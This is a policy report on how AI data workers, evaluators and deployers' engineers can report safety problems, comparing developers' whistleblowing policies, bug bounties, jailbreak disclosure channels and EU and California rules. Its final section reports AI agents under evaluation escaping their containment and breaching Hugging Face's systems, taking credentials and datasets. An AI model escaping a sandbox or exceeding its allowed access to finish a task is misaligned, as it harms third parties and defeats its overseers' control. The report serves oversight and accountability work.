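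Employers may delete the records a worker needs to contest such a decision. Teleperformance told one of the five that it deletes performance appraisals, attendance records and training records 12 or 20 months after an employee leaves the system, and that it had already done so. Sama's NDA lasted five years. If another firm combined similar rules, a former worker could still be bound to silence long after the firm had deleted the evidence of their good performance.

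Migrants who lose their jobs can also lose the right to stay in the country. Tighanimine and colleagues note that foreign data workers in richer countries often have visas tied to their employer, which discourages them from talking about their conditions. Content moderators in Europe are typically migrants, according to an article republished by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. In it, Antonio Casilli, who studies click work, calls their contracts "NDAs disguised as work contracts".

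Participants in all three consultations for GIZ's *Fragmented Responsibility* (2026) agreed that layers of subcontracting also obscure who is accountable. One participant said that workers in the Philippines instead use social media to warn each other about unethical requests from clients. These warnings may protect other workers, but they don't reach anyone who can change the model.

### What engineers and evaluators can't see or say

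There is much less evidence about deployers' engineers and evaluators' staff, but how they access a model suggests what difficulties they would face. They normally know whose model it is, and most have steadier jobs than annotators, but they often lack proof.

The clinics' engineer, who reaches the model through a cloud company, can't inspect the developer's logs or the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training). If the chatbot starts giving wrong doses after an update, the engineer can show that the answers changed but not why. The developer may no longer offer the old version for comparison, and it can reasonably ask whether the fault lies in the clinics' software. The best evidence would be the conversations, but they contain patients' medical details. A deployer that runs a model with downloadable weights on its own machines is in a better position because it can keep the old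 version and repeat the test.

Commercial agreements may also restrict what the engineer can pass on. The clinics' contract with a cloud company could make test results or technical details confidential, and the engineer has probably never read it. The safe course is to ask the legal department, whose job is to protect the clinics from a claim for breach of contract. An engineer who has only partly confirmed a suspicion may decide it isn't worth asking.

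An evaluator's employee can usually see more, but only because the developer allows it. To explain to an outsider why a test was too short, the employee would have to reveal how long it lasted and what access the developer gave, and an evaluation agreement is likely to keep both confidential. Outside experts may be unable to repeat the work. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms*, a 2026 paper on the terms of use of language models, describes a broader decline in researchers' access, which companies have reduced, charged for or removed. Some platforms no longer let researchers share data even for peer review.

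The evaluator's managers also have a reason to discourage the employee, because the evaluator would lose the project, and perhaps much of its income, if the developer withheld its next model. Silva found that a single client sometimes accounts for between 14% and 48% of a data vendor's revenue. Evaluators may depend less on one developer, but only a few companies train the most capable models, so an evaluator that loses access to one of them can't easily replace it.

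### What the secrecy protects

Companies have good reasons for some of this secrecy. Labelling instructions can reveal what a developer is building and where its models are weak. When Meta announced in June 2025 that it would buy 49% of Scale AI, Google quickly decided to stop using Scale AI, reportedly to keep Meta from learning about Google's strategy, priorities and data. Google had reportedly been paying Scale AI about $150 million.

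User privacy is an even stronger reason for confidentiality. The annotators who saw naked people in footage from Meta's glasses should not be free to share the clips. Security is another reason, because anyone who wanted a model to explain how to cause harm could use a red-teamer's prompt that makes it do so.

A narrow exemption for safety reports could respect all three interests by limiting who receives the report and what goes into it. It would let workers describe a danger to the developer, a regulator or a lawyer despite any NDA with their own employer. A report to the developer doesn't reveal its secrets to a rival. An annotator could identify a clip by its task number instead of copying it, and a red-teamer could send the working prompt only to people who need it to test the fault. Reports to a regulator carry more risk because another organisation has to keep the material safe.

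Shivakumar and Bhattacharjee propose a different limit, under which NDAs would cover proprietary data but not working conditions. A rater could then talk about a five-minute time limit, but might still be barred from quoting the model's false medical answer or the instructions that let it through, because a company could call both proprietary. For safety concerns, it therefore makes more sense to base the exemption on who receives the information than on what type it is.

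A vendor could no longer count on hiding rushed work from its client, and a developer that prefers not to name its suppliers might have to explain them to a regulator. Neither interest has much to do with trade secrets, privacy or security. Whether to include journalists is a harder question. Excluding them would better protect the people in the footage but leave disclosures like those of the Sama annotators unprotected.

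## The developers' own channels and who may use them

A worker who knows which developer a model belongs to, and believes their NDA allows a report, still needs that developer to accept reports from outsiders. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, publishes a twice-yearly assessment of AI developers. According to its *AI Safety Index* (2026), only two of nine leading developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, had published a whistleblowing policy by June 2026. Google, Meta and xAI have described parts of theirs in codes of conduct or in answers to the institute's surveys. A survey answer is weaker evidence than a published policy, because nobody outside the company can check the wording behind it and a contractor can't show it to a manager.

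OpenAI published its first policy on raising concerns in October 2024, a few months after insiders complained that its NDAs appeared to make staff ask permission before going to regulators. According to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, OpenAI denied ever trying to prevent such reports. The first version was three pages long, while OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), dated 12 January, has 13 pages and treats AI safety as a separate subject.

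Anthropic followed in December 2025, but its published policy covers only suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it manages the risks of its most capable models. Its other internal policies, still unpublished, cover breaches of the law and other misconduct. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) describes a version in which reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, or to Anthropic's president if the report is about the officer. The officer knows the subject well but may end up judging their own work. The Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic ten out of ten for the expertise and resources of its investigators and five out of ten for the impartiality of whoever receives the report.

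### Who is covered

*Call on AI companies*, a post supporting AIWI's campaign for published policies, points out that a company can open its internal reporting system to suppliers and customers. Anthropic, Google and Meta have each told the Future of Life Institute that they protect contractors, research collaborators and "suppliers and vendors with access to company systems" from retaliation. In the institute's *Whistleblowing policies* (2025), a set of survey responses, OpenAI listed only current employees and contractors as protected, but by 2026 it had added collaborators, suppliers and people who help a whistleblower.

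The questionnaire's phrase about suppliers could exclude many data workers, because an annotator who labels images on an outsourcing firm's own platform may never access the developer's systems. The questionnaire also had no option for customers' staff, so none of the companies had to decide whether a deployer's engineer would be protected.

In the table below, "unknown" means the answer isn't established, not "no". The entries for Google and xAI come mostly from their 2025 survey answers. Google reported no changes in 2026, and xAI did not respond that year.

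| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta | Microsoft | xAI | Alibaba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the policy public? | Yes | In part | Code of conduct only | Code of conduct and harassment policy | Unknown; publishes yearly statistics | No | Code of ethics only |
| Freelancers | Yes | Yes | Yes, with fewer channels | Yes | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Suppliers' employees | Yes | If they have system access | If they have system access | If they have system access | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
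| Evaluators | Probably | Apparently; exact scope unclear | Probably | Probably | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Deployers' staff | Not as customers | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Anonymous reports | Yes, with replies | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, for employees | Yes, method unspecified | Unknown |
| Who receives a safety report | Compliance, with technical experts | Responsible Scaling Officer (2025 version) | Ethics officer, compliance, legal, HR and others | Chief AI Officer and others, under a planned procedure | Unknown | Manager, legal or HR | Compliance officer |
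| Does it reach the board? | It can | Unknown | It can, directly | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Promised reply | Notice when the review ends | Unknown | Receipt in 7 days, update in 30, outcome in 90 | Unknown | Unknown | No deadline | Unknown |
| Is retaliation against outsiders forbidden? | Yes | Yes, for the groups above | Yes, for the groups above | Yes, for the groups above | Unknown; forbidden for employees | Unknown | Unknown |

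Some of these policies would exclude a safety concern because of its subject, no matter who raised it. When the institute asked xAI in 2025 what its policy explicitly covered, xAI selected only violations of laws and regulations, which would leave out a rater's worry about rushed work. Alibaba's code covers breaches of the law, the code itself and company policies. The institute found no public whistleblowing policy at DeepSeek or Z.ai, two other Chinese developers, though they may have internal ones.

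Meta was still writing a procedure for reporting AI risks when it answered the 2026 survey. Reports of a catastrophic danger or a breach of its safety framework would go to its Chief AI Officer and its Director of Alignment and Risk, who should be able to judge them. Meta's description of the procedure mentions only employees, although its general policy protects more people.

The index doesn't cover Microsoft, but the institute mentions that the company publishes yearly whistleblowing statistics. Such figures can show that people use a channel, but not what happens to a report like Shane Jones's, which his managers referred to OpenAI.

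### Five people and one policy

OpenAI has different procedures for handling reports of misconduct and AI safety concerns. Both kinds of report can start at the Integrity Line, a web service through which the company's Compliance team can correspond with someone without learning who they are.

OpenAI handles misconduct reports much as an ordinary ethics hotline would. It aims to acknowledge a report within two business days and normally updates the reporter within 30 days. An investigator collects documents and interviews people to establish whether someone broke a law or a company rule, so the process suits a report of theft or harassment better than one about a dangerous model.

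For a safety concern, Compliance consults people who know the technical subject. Together they check whether the right decision-makers have enough information, and they can take the matter to senior leadership, OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI states that this is not a formal investigation. It promises to tell the reporter when the review has ended but sets no deadline for it. Firm reply times apply only to the other procedure, in which an investigator looks for a broken rule.

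The safety researcher at the developer has the easiest path. OpenAI prefers people to raise safety concerns in ordinary discussion, because judging them takes a lot of context, and the researcher already takes part in those discussions. If discussion doesn't resolve the concern, Compliance can show the failed test to people who understand it. But the review might not finish until after the model's release. Compliance might also end the review quickly if it concludes that the right people have already made the decision.

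The freelance red-teamer counts as a member of OpenAI's "extended workforce". If the model still gives a dangerous answer after a fix, that matches one of the policy's examples, insufficient mitigations for a known risk. Freelancers are seldom in launch meetings, so the Integrity Line may be the first place they turn. The policy defines retaliation as any adverse action taken because someone used their rights under it. That is broad enough to include no longer offering a freelancer tasks, though the policy's examples, such as dismissal and demotion, come from regular employment. OpenAI may contact some reporters 30 to 45 days after an investigation closes to check for retaliation, but this check is part of the misconduct procedure, and a freelancer between projects might not have noticed any retaliation by then.

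An evaluator's employee is probably covered too, either as someone providing services to OpenAI or as a research collaborator. Their concern is that the testing period was too short to support the conclusion OpenAI wants to publish. When the Future of Life Institute asked OpenAI which concerns its policy explicitly covers, OpenAI ticked four of the five options, omitting misleading communications about AI capabilities to regulators, evaluators and the public. Anthropic, Google and Meta ticked all five. The employee could still describe the problem as a gap in red-teaming, which OpenAI lists as a safety concern.

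OpenAI also told the institute that findings from pre-release testing are under an NDA and can't be published without OpenAI's approval. METR, an evaluator that published after such a review, said it had not changed its conclusions or tone as a result. A report to Compliance stays inside OpenAI, so it shouldn't need that approval. However, the policy's main text protects individuals, not an evaluation organization that might lose access to the next model. Only the EU appendix extends protection to companies connected with the reporter, and only where EU law requires it.

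The clinics' engineer is a customer of OpenAI, not an employee, so the policy doesn't cover them. They could probably submit a report through the Integrity Line, but OpenAI doesn't promise them a reply or protection, and it doesn't control how the clinics treat their staff. Anthropic gives users an email address for reporting safety problems, according to its *Voluntary commitments*, but only employees can use its emergency alerts, internal forum and anonymous channel. Mistral, a French developer, says it has an anonymous channel for users. Developers also offer bug bounties and forms for reporting flaws.

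### What a supplier code can do for an annotator

If the annotator in Nairobi labels data for OpenAI, the company's *Supplier Code of Conduct* (2026), updated on 15 October, matters as much as the policy. It prohibits suppliers from preventing or discouraging anyone from reporting concerns directly to OpenAI or to a government authority, and it opens the Integrity Line to concerns about OpenAI-related work. An outsourcing firm that used an NDA as broad as Sama's to stop an annotator from writing to OpenAI would be violating the code.

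Suppliers must also run their own channels and open them to subcontracted, agency, platform and remote workers. The code's flow-down clause, a contract term that a buyer requires its supplier to pass on to companies further down the chain, requires relevant subcontractors to adopt the code or an equivalent standard. A commitment that bound only the vendor would not cover workers like the GlobalLogic raters who came through staffing firms.

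The code's ban on retaliation is narrower than its rule on direct reports, because it protects only people who raise breaches of the law or of the code. The annotator's complaint about time pressure qualifies, since suppliers may not demand an excessive work pace or the "concealment of concerns" to meet targets. A report that the firm is passing off guesses as careful labels would also qualify, because suppliers must not conceal safety-relevant defects in data. But suppose the outsourcing firm has done nothing wrong, and the annotator notices that OpenAI's model gives false medical advice. OpenAI's own policy treats that as a safety concern and forbids retaliation against anyone who raises one in good faith. It isn't obviously a breach of the supplier code, though, so the annotator is better protected when reporting the supplier than when reporting the model.

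OpenAI's power to enforce either promise comes from its contract with the supplier. It can demand a correction or stop buying, but if it stops buying, the annotator could lose the job that the rule was meant to protect. OpenAI could avoid this by requiring the supplier to reinstate the annotator. The code obliges suppliers to cooperate on "reasonable remediation steps", though it doesn't mention reinstatement.

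The annotator also has to learn that the line is open to them. Under a footnote in the January policy, extended workers should report misconduct to their own employer first, unless it involves OpenAI employees or is an emergency. The footnote doesn't apply to safety concerns, and the October code allows workers to report directly, but a worker who finds only the policy could easily conclude that a complaint about rushed ratings should go to their team leader. OpenAI (2026) also described the Integrity Line as a service for its employees when it announced the policy.

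### How outsiders rate the policies

The Future of Life Institute scores whistleblowing policies on 29 items, each from zero to ten. The institute took items from an international standard for whistleblowing systems, International Chamber of Commerce guidelines and the EU's whistleblowing directive, and added others specific to AI. The items fall into five groups: channels and coverage, protection, investigation, governance of the system, and AI safety. A company gets zero on any item for which the institute has no information. In July 2026 Anthropic scored 5.7, Google 5.6, OpenAI 5.4, Meta 4.7, xAI 1.0, Alibaba and Mistral 0.5 each, and DeepSeek and Z.ai zero.

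The low scores partly reflect a lack of disclosure, since a developer with a good policy that it never mentions would score the same as one with no policy.

The score differences among the top three developers mean little. The institute gave OpenAI zero for anonymous two-way reporting, although OpenAI's policy describes it. The overall score appears to be the average of the five groups, and this item is one of eight in the first group, so full marks for it would add a quarter of a point and bring OpenAI level with Google. Google got zero for acknowledging reports within seven days, even though it had told the institute that it does this. OpenAI got full marks for its reply times, but these apply only to reports of misconduct.

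Coverage of outsiders has little effect on a developer's score in the index. It is one of the eight items, so a developer that protected only its own staff would lose at most a quarter of a point out of ten. The index is a reasonable guide for an employee choosing between developers but a poor one for an annotator. Its most useful finding for both may be that all nine companies scored zero for monitoring retaliation for a year after a case and for measuring whether their systems work.

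A panel of experts also grades each company's governance, considering its conduct as well as its documents. Anthropic received a B, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C-minus, Meta a D-plus and xAI an F. Reviewers marked Meta down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former Facebook policy director who wrote a critical memoir and faces a penalty of $50,000 for each breach. The cases in the index's record of whistleblowing concern people who worked for the developers themselves, so they give hardly any indication of how a developer would treat a supplier's worker.

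The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) rates how open companies are about their reporting policies, not how good the policies are. Its campaign page, *AI Companies*, distinguishes three levels. At Level 0 a company acknowledges that it has a policy, at Level 1 it publishes the policy, and at Level 2 it also publishes results, such as the number of reports, the share that are anonymous and how many reporters later left. No AI developer on the page has reached Level 2. The page's table still shows only OpenAI at Level 1, although AIWI counted Anthropic as having published its policy in December 2025. Level 2 figures would be especially informative if companies split them by type of reporter, since a developer that had never received a report from a supplier's worker would then have to explain why.

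AIWI examined OpenAI's policy more closely, with help from lawyers and academics. It sent the company 13 recommendations on the 2024 version, and the 2026 version addressed eight of them at least in part, according to AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026). AIWI praised the policy for treating safety concerns separately. Among the remaining gaps, the policy has no appeal procedure and no binding language that would let someone enforce the promise of protection beyond what the law already provides. It also omits the monthly updates that California requires for certain reports. The two assessments aren't fully independent, because AIWI supported the institute's research on policy quality.

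There is less evidence about what staff think of these channels. AIWI interviewed current and former employees and contractors of leading developers and reports that a large share did not know or understand their company's system. In its anonymous survey, one insider was uncomfortable even asking about the procedures. Another expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". AIWI gives no sample size or percentages, so these answers show that some insiders distrust the channels but not how many. Contractors probably know less about the channels than employees do, because they receive less company training and internal news.

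AIWI advises insiders to see an independent lawyer before they report anything serious. It cites research in which people who had reported internally made up more than 90% of corporate retaliation cases under US federal whistleblower laws. That share would be high even if internal reports were no riskier than others, because most whistleblowers report inside the company first. About three quarters of those who received awards from the US financial regulator in 2021 had done so. The 90% figure is therefore not a strong argument against using a company's channel. The advice to see a lawyer is still sound, but a rater on $14.50 an hour would find it hard to follow.

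### The White House accord

On 3 December 2026 the White House said that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The six are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI; Microsoft is not among them. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Both deadlines implement the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments signed with President Trump on 29 September.

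A safety team or an auditor could make a reporting channel work better, though neither is a channel itself. Compliance staff could pass a rater's report to the safety team, and an auditor could interview a data vendor's workers about time limits if the developer's contracts allowed it. It is still unclear whether the accord or the coming standards will require companies to accept reports from their own staff, let alone from suppliers. Such a requirement would fit well in the standards.

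## How a deployer's staff can get a report to the developer or a regulator

Suppose a model update causes the clinics' chatbot to start telling some patients to take twice the correct dose of a medicine. The engineer who notices tells a manager or writes to the clinics' ethics line. If the clinics take the report seriously, someone raises it with their contact at the cloud company or the developer, where someone else decides whether to fix the model. At each handover, someone who manages a budget can stop the report. The engineer can also go straight to a regulator, but most of the rules that would require a regulator or a company to act on this report don't apply yet.

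### Inside the deployer

A manager's cheapest response is often to fix the problem locally. The clinics could add a filter that blocks any answer containing a dose. That would protect their own patients, but the clinics would have little commercial reason to tell the developer, and every other deployer of the model would still have the fault. Withdrawing the chatbot costs more, because the clinics would need people to answer the questions again. Before doing that, a manager may want stronger proof than the engineer can get.

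ISO/IEC 42001, a voluntary international standard for managing AI, covers this first step. According to Aviso Consultancy, control A.3.3 says an organisation should give people a way to raise concerns about its own role in an AI system, at any stage of the system's life. Such a channel suits the engineer better than a hotline for reporting lawbreaking, but it covers only what the clinics do. The clinics could follow the control by recording the wrong doses and adding the filter, without telling anyone upstream.

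According to ISMS.online's *ISO 42001 Annex A Control A.8.3*, an organisation should make it easy for any outsider to give a warning. A developer that follows the standard should therefore accept a report from the clinics, but neither control requires the clinics to send one.

In November 2025, after months of protest by employees and activists, Microsoft added a channel for employees to report concerns about how it develops and deploys its technology. The Guardian had reported that Israeli military intelligence used Microsoft's Azure cloud to store intercepted Palestinian phone calls. Microsoft found evidence for parts of the report and cut off some of the services. The company's president, Brad Smith, announced the channel in a memo that GeekWire published. Employees can file reports under "Trusted Technology Review", a new heading in Microsoft's Integrity Portal, and the company's existing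 promises of anonymity and protection from retaliation apply.

Microsoft sends the portal's reports to a central team, so they don't depend on line managers like those who referred Shane Jones to OpenAI. But the new heading is for practices that may violate Microsoft's policies, so an employee might struggle to use it to report a model that gives dangerous answers even though everyone has followed the rules. Smith also didn't explain what the team would do about a fault in a model that another company had trained.

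### The contact at the developer

The clinics' obvious contact is whoever manages their account. If they rent the model through a cloud company, that person works for the cloud company, which then has to decide whether to pass the report on to the developer. A support agent might blame the clinics' software and close the case. The clinics' lawyers might not want to send the report, because a written admission that the chatbot gave wrong doses could help a patient who sues.

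Developers may have a similar worry. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) cites legal scholars who warned that developers might avoid documenting their models' risks because the record could help plaintiffs prove negligence. This gives developers a motive to leave a report unanswered, though it doesn't show that any has done so for that reason.

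Even a report that arrives may lack the details needed to investigate it. Developers told Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (*FLARE-AI*, 2026) that they need to know the model's version, how the user reached it and where the problem occurred. The same model may be available on the developer's website, through a programming interface and inside other companies' products. Most of the reporting systems the researchers studied ask only for the model's name or leave the other details to an open text box. The clinics' engineer could supply most of these details, but an account manager summarising the problem in an email might leave them out.

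### What the flaw programmes accept

The engineer could bypass the account manager and send the developer a flaw report. Many developers run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for finding faults. These programmes come from software security, where a typical fault lets an attacker read other people's data. When a chatbot states a wrong dose as fact, the error is usually called a hallucination.

*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* counted how often AI vendors' disclosure policies explicitly accept or exclude each type of fault. The policies accepted unauthorised access to data nine times and never excluded it. They accepted hallucinations once and excluded them six times, and accepted jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards, three times and excluded them eight times. Some vendors objected that they couldn't reproduce such faults consistently or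 fix them directly. Those are sensible reasons for not paying a fixed reward, since a developer can fix a data leak and confirm the fix, while retraining might only make wrong doses rarer. They are weaker reasons for not providing a way to report these faults.

OpenAI (2026) launched a Safety Bug Bounty on 25 March that covers more than security flaws. It includes, for example, hidden text that hijacks a user's AI agent, if the attack works at least half the time. Jailbreaks are out of scope, although OpenAI sometimes runs private programmes for particular dangers. OpenAI considers other flaws case by case if they lead directly to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". The wrong doses would meet the first condition but perhaps not the second, because the engineer can't see what in the model needs to change.

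The May 2026 version of Anthropic's bounty policy excludes problems with a model's answers, including hallucinations, and gives a separate email address for safety issues. Anthropic's voluntary commitments list a different address for users. Longpre and colleagues found that developers often have two or three addresses for different kinds of report, and that this confuses even experienced researchers.

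Google's bounty for AI products also excludes jailbreaks and alignment issues, SecurityWeek reported. Google encourages people to report problems with content, but says a reward programme is the wrong format for such reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the feedback buttons in Google's products instead. A thumbs-down let them label an answer unsafe, but they got no acknowledgement and couldn't track the report. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI's safety address about a method that bypassed its model's safeguards on many subjects, and received only an automated response.

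Gleave also gives a rare public account of an evaluator's experience. He runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for several developers before release. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that developers listen to its findings but dispute how severe the problems are, set their own timetable for fixing them and don't promise to act. Both want developers to take outside testers more seriously, so their account isn't neutral, but it suggests that even an organisation with personal contacts can't make a developer respond.

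Some channels also restrict what a reporter may tell others. OpenAI and Anthropic run bounties for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and participants must sign an NDA. Anthropic's ordinary bounty doesn't require an NDA, but Anthropic asks people not to tell any third party about a vulnerability until it confirms in writing that they may. They may still report similar flaws in other companies' services. Under these terms, an engineer who found a security flaw could warn a rival developer whose model had the same weakness, but would have to wait for Anthropic's permission before warning another clinic that used Anthropic's model.

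Anthropic has since opened a less restrictive channel for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. Anyone can submit a jailbreak without an NDA, tell other affected developers and publish it once the timing is agreed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute this openness to outside pressure, because the US government had reportedly suspended access to Claude Fable 5 days after launch over its hacking abilities. The channel pays no reward and wouldn't cover an error such as a wrong dose.

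### Safe harbour and its limits

To find out why the chatbot gives wrong doses, the engineer might need to try hundreds of questions, including some that the developer's terms forbid. A legal safe harbour is a promise not to take legal action against people who test in good faith and report what they find. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) argued in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* that AI companies discourage safety research by implicitly threatening to ban independent researchers who reveal flaws.

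According to CyberScoop, the US Justice Department announced in 2022 that it would stop bringing criminal charges under the main federal hacking law over good-faith security research. It was less clear whether testing a model for harmful answers counted as security research. In January 2026, HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties, published a standard safe harbour for AI testing, which protects testers only from organisations that adopt it (HackerOne, 2026).

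Safe harbours were already more common in policies that mention AI. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* found them in 67% of those policies, compared with 18% of the others. But the wording can leave the company a lot of discretion. Anthropic's promise applies if the company decides, in its "sole determination", that the person made a good-faith effort to follow its policy.

The clinics could still dismiss the engineer for testing without permission or for revealing that patients received wrong doses.

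### Why one flaw may concern many companies

A report may need to reach several developers, because an attack that works on one company's model will often work on another's. Deployers need to know too, so they can restrict their products until the weakness is fixed. The clinics' engineer doesn't know who else uses the model. The developer and the cloud company know their own customers, but they could lose sales by telling them about a dangerous fault.

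In 2025 more than 30 researchers, led by Shayne Longpre of MIT, proposed a common system for such reports. They wanted AI companies to give outsiders permission to probe their models and a way to disclose flaws publicly, according to MIT Media Lab's *Researchers Propose a Better Way to Report Dangerous AI Flaws*. Stanford HAI says their standard report template borrows from software security and comes with good-faith rules, such as doing no harm to users and protecting privacy.

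A coordination centre could distribute the reports by subject. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) gives the example of Meta subscribing to every report tagged with its model Llama 3.3 and a government agency subscribing to reports about cybersecurity. A deployer could subscribe to reports about the model it rents. The clinics would then hear about a fault that another customer had found, even if the developer preferred not to tell them.

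Longpre and several colleagues compared 12 existing reporting systems before building a tool for part of the reporting process. Only three of the systems allowed anonymous reports, and the forms ranged from seven to 53 fields. They found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, even when those competitors' models could plausibly have the same weakness. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) write in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that someone who wanted to warn a dozen organisations might spend a day or more filling in forms.

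Their tool, FLARE-AI, requires six answers and accepts up to 30. It turns them into a report that software can read and suggests which developers, security agencies and incident databases should receive it. It takes reports of every kind of flaw, so the engineer wouldn't have to decide whether a wrong dose counts as a vulnerability.

Zhu and colleagues released FLARE-AI as a demonstration on 1 July 2026, when it delivered reports to only a few organisations that had agreed to take them. It doesn't format reports for regulators, and the researchers left to future work the problem of flaws that spread through supply chains. They consulted 49 experts from developers, universities, security bodies and similar organisations, but had no separate category for companies that only use models. At that stage, the clinics' engineer could use the tool to write a better report and find out where to send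 it, but would probably have to send most copies personally.

### Duties and complaints under the EU AI Act

A legal duty to report would leave a manager less room to put commercial interests first. The EU AI Act, passed in 2024, imposes this duty on deployers of "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or decide which emergency patients to treat first. If a deployer has reason to think that such a system endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights even when used as instructed, it must suspend use and tell both the provider and the national market surveillance authority, which enforces the rules. After a serious incident, it must inform the provider first and then the authority.

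The 2026 amendments postponed these duties, but the rights to complain already apply.

| Duty or right | Who has it | Who receives the report | In force in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warn of a risk | Deployer of a high-risk system | Provider or distributor, and the national authority | No; from 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| Report a serious incident | Deployer of a high-risk system | Provider, then importer or distributor and the national authority | No; same dates |
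| Report a serious incident, normally within 15 days | Provider of a high-risk system | National authority | Not in practice, because the high-risk rules are postponed |
| Report a serious incident involving a general-purpose model | Developer of a model that poses "systemic risk" | The EU's AI Office | Yes, since August 2025 |
| Complain about a breach of the Act | Anyone | National authority | Yes, since August 2026 |
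| Complain about a general-purpose model's developer | Downstream provider | The EU's AI Office | Yes, since August 2026 |

The Act's "provider" is the company that puts an AI system on the market under its own name. If the clinics bought a finished chatbot, the provider is the chatbot's vendor, which may rent the model from another developer. So even after 2027, the clinics could do everything the law requires and still depend on the vendor to pass their warning on to the developer.

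A serious incident must also involve actual harm, such as death, serious damage to someone's health or a breach of fundamental rights. If a nurse catches the wrong dose before the patient takes it, the clinics have no serious incident to report, although the separate duty to warn of a risk could still apply if the chatbot counts as high-risk.

The engineer can complain to the national authority today, without the clinics' consent. But the complaint has to allege a breach of the Act, and the accuracy requirements for high-risk systems don't apply yet. A chatbot that gives the wrong dose may therefore not breach the Act if it discloses that it is an AI, though other laws, such as those on medical devices, might cover it. Hiding that it is an AI could already be a breach. The authority must take complaints into account, but the Act doesn't entitle the engineer to a decision on the case. The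 engineer's protection from retaliation depends mainly on the EU Whistleblower Directive.

The right to complain about a general-purpose model belongs to companies that build the model into their own AI systems. The clinics would probably qualify if they made the chatbot themselves. They could argue, for instance, that the developer hadn't given them the information the Act requires about the model's limitations. The AI Office can investigate the developer more easily than a national authority could. But the clinics' management would have to decide whether to complain about a supplier it depends on, and it could still stop the report for commercial reasons.

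### California's incident reports

California allows anyone to report an AI incident to the state. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) required the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) to set up a reporting mechanism for developers and the public, and Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* now links to a portal that accepts confidential reports from both. Under the law, a report includes the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies, and whether it was connected with a developer's internal use of a model. The clinics' engineer could easily provide the first two, but the last two may require information that only the developer has.

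The law applies to "frontier" models, which a developer has trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. It recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that leads to death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over a billion dollars of damage
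- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

Wrong doses from a chatbot wouldn't normally fit any of them. Under the law, even harm to more than 50 patients would count as a catastrophic risk only if the model helped create certain weapons, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped control.

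A developer must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. If it finds an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. A large developer that fails to report faces a penalty of up to $1 million. Deployers don't have these reporting duties. The emergency office must review reports from developers, but the law lets it choose whether to review reports from the public. An engineer's report could therefore go unread even though the office must review the developer's report of the same incident.

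The California law also requires frontier developers to publish a way for people to contact them when they release a new model. That could help the engineer find an address, but the law sets no deadline for answering messages from the public. Its whistleblower rules wouldn't help the engineer because they cover only certain employees.

Incident reports are exempt from California's public-records law. Starting in January 2027, the emergency office must publish a yearly summary of the reports without names. Deployers may learn from it that a type of incident has occurred, but perhaps not whether it involved the model they use.

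### Who knew what about the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face had a similar problem to the clinics' engineer, although it wasn't acting as a deployer of these models. It could see the damage, but another company had the information that explained it.

OpenAI had been testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in late May the company saw models escaping the closed environment meant to contain them and let the evaluation continue. Hugging Face later recovered records of about 17,600 actions the AI agents took between 9 and 13 July, according to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026). The agents reached internal passwords and other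 credentials, as well as five customer datasets.

Hugging Face announced the intrusion the following week. It could tell that an autonomous AI system was responsible, but not which model. On 21 July OpenAI said the models were its own, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). One was GPT-5.6 Sol and the other was an unreleased model. The public learned about the missed signs only on 26 August, when OpenAI published a technical report. OpenAI explained that the models had been trying to complete their cybersecurity tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

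An outside reporting channel could have done little for Hugging Face in May, because nobody knew which company the models would reach. The useful step was to stop the evaluation, which only OpenAI could do. By mid-July, Hugging Face had detailed evidence but no obvious place to send it. A centre that could ask every developer the same question at once would have suited this case better than any one developer's form.

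OpenAI said in the technical report that it was centralising and strengthening its incident response. It had first treated the breach mainly as a security problem, but by September it saw the cause as models using unacceptable strategies to solve hard tasks. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* also covered effects on other outside parties. A company that had noticed something odd in its own systems that summer could now ask whether OpenAI's models were responsible.

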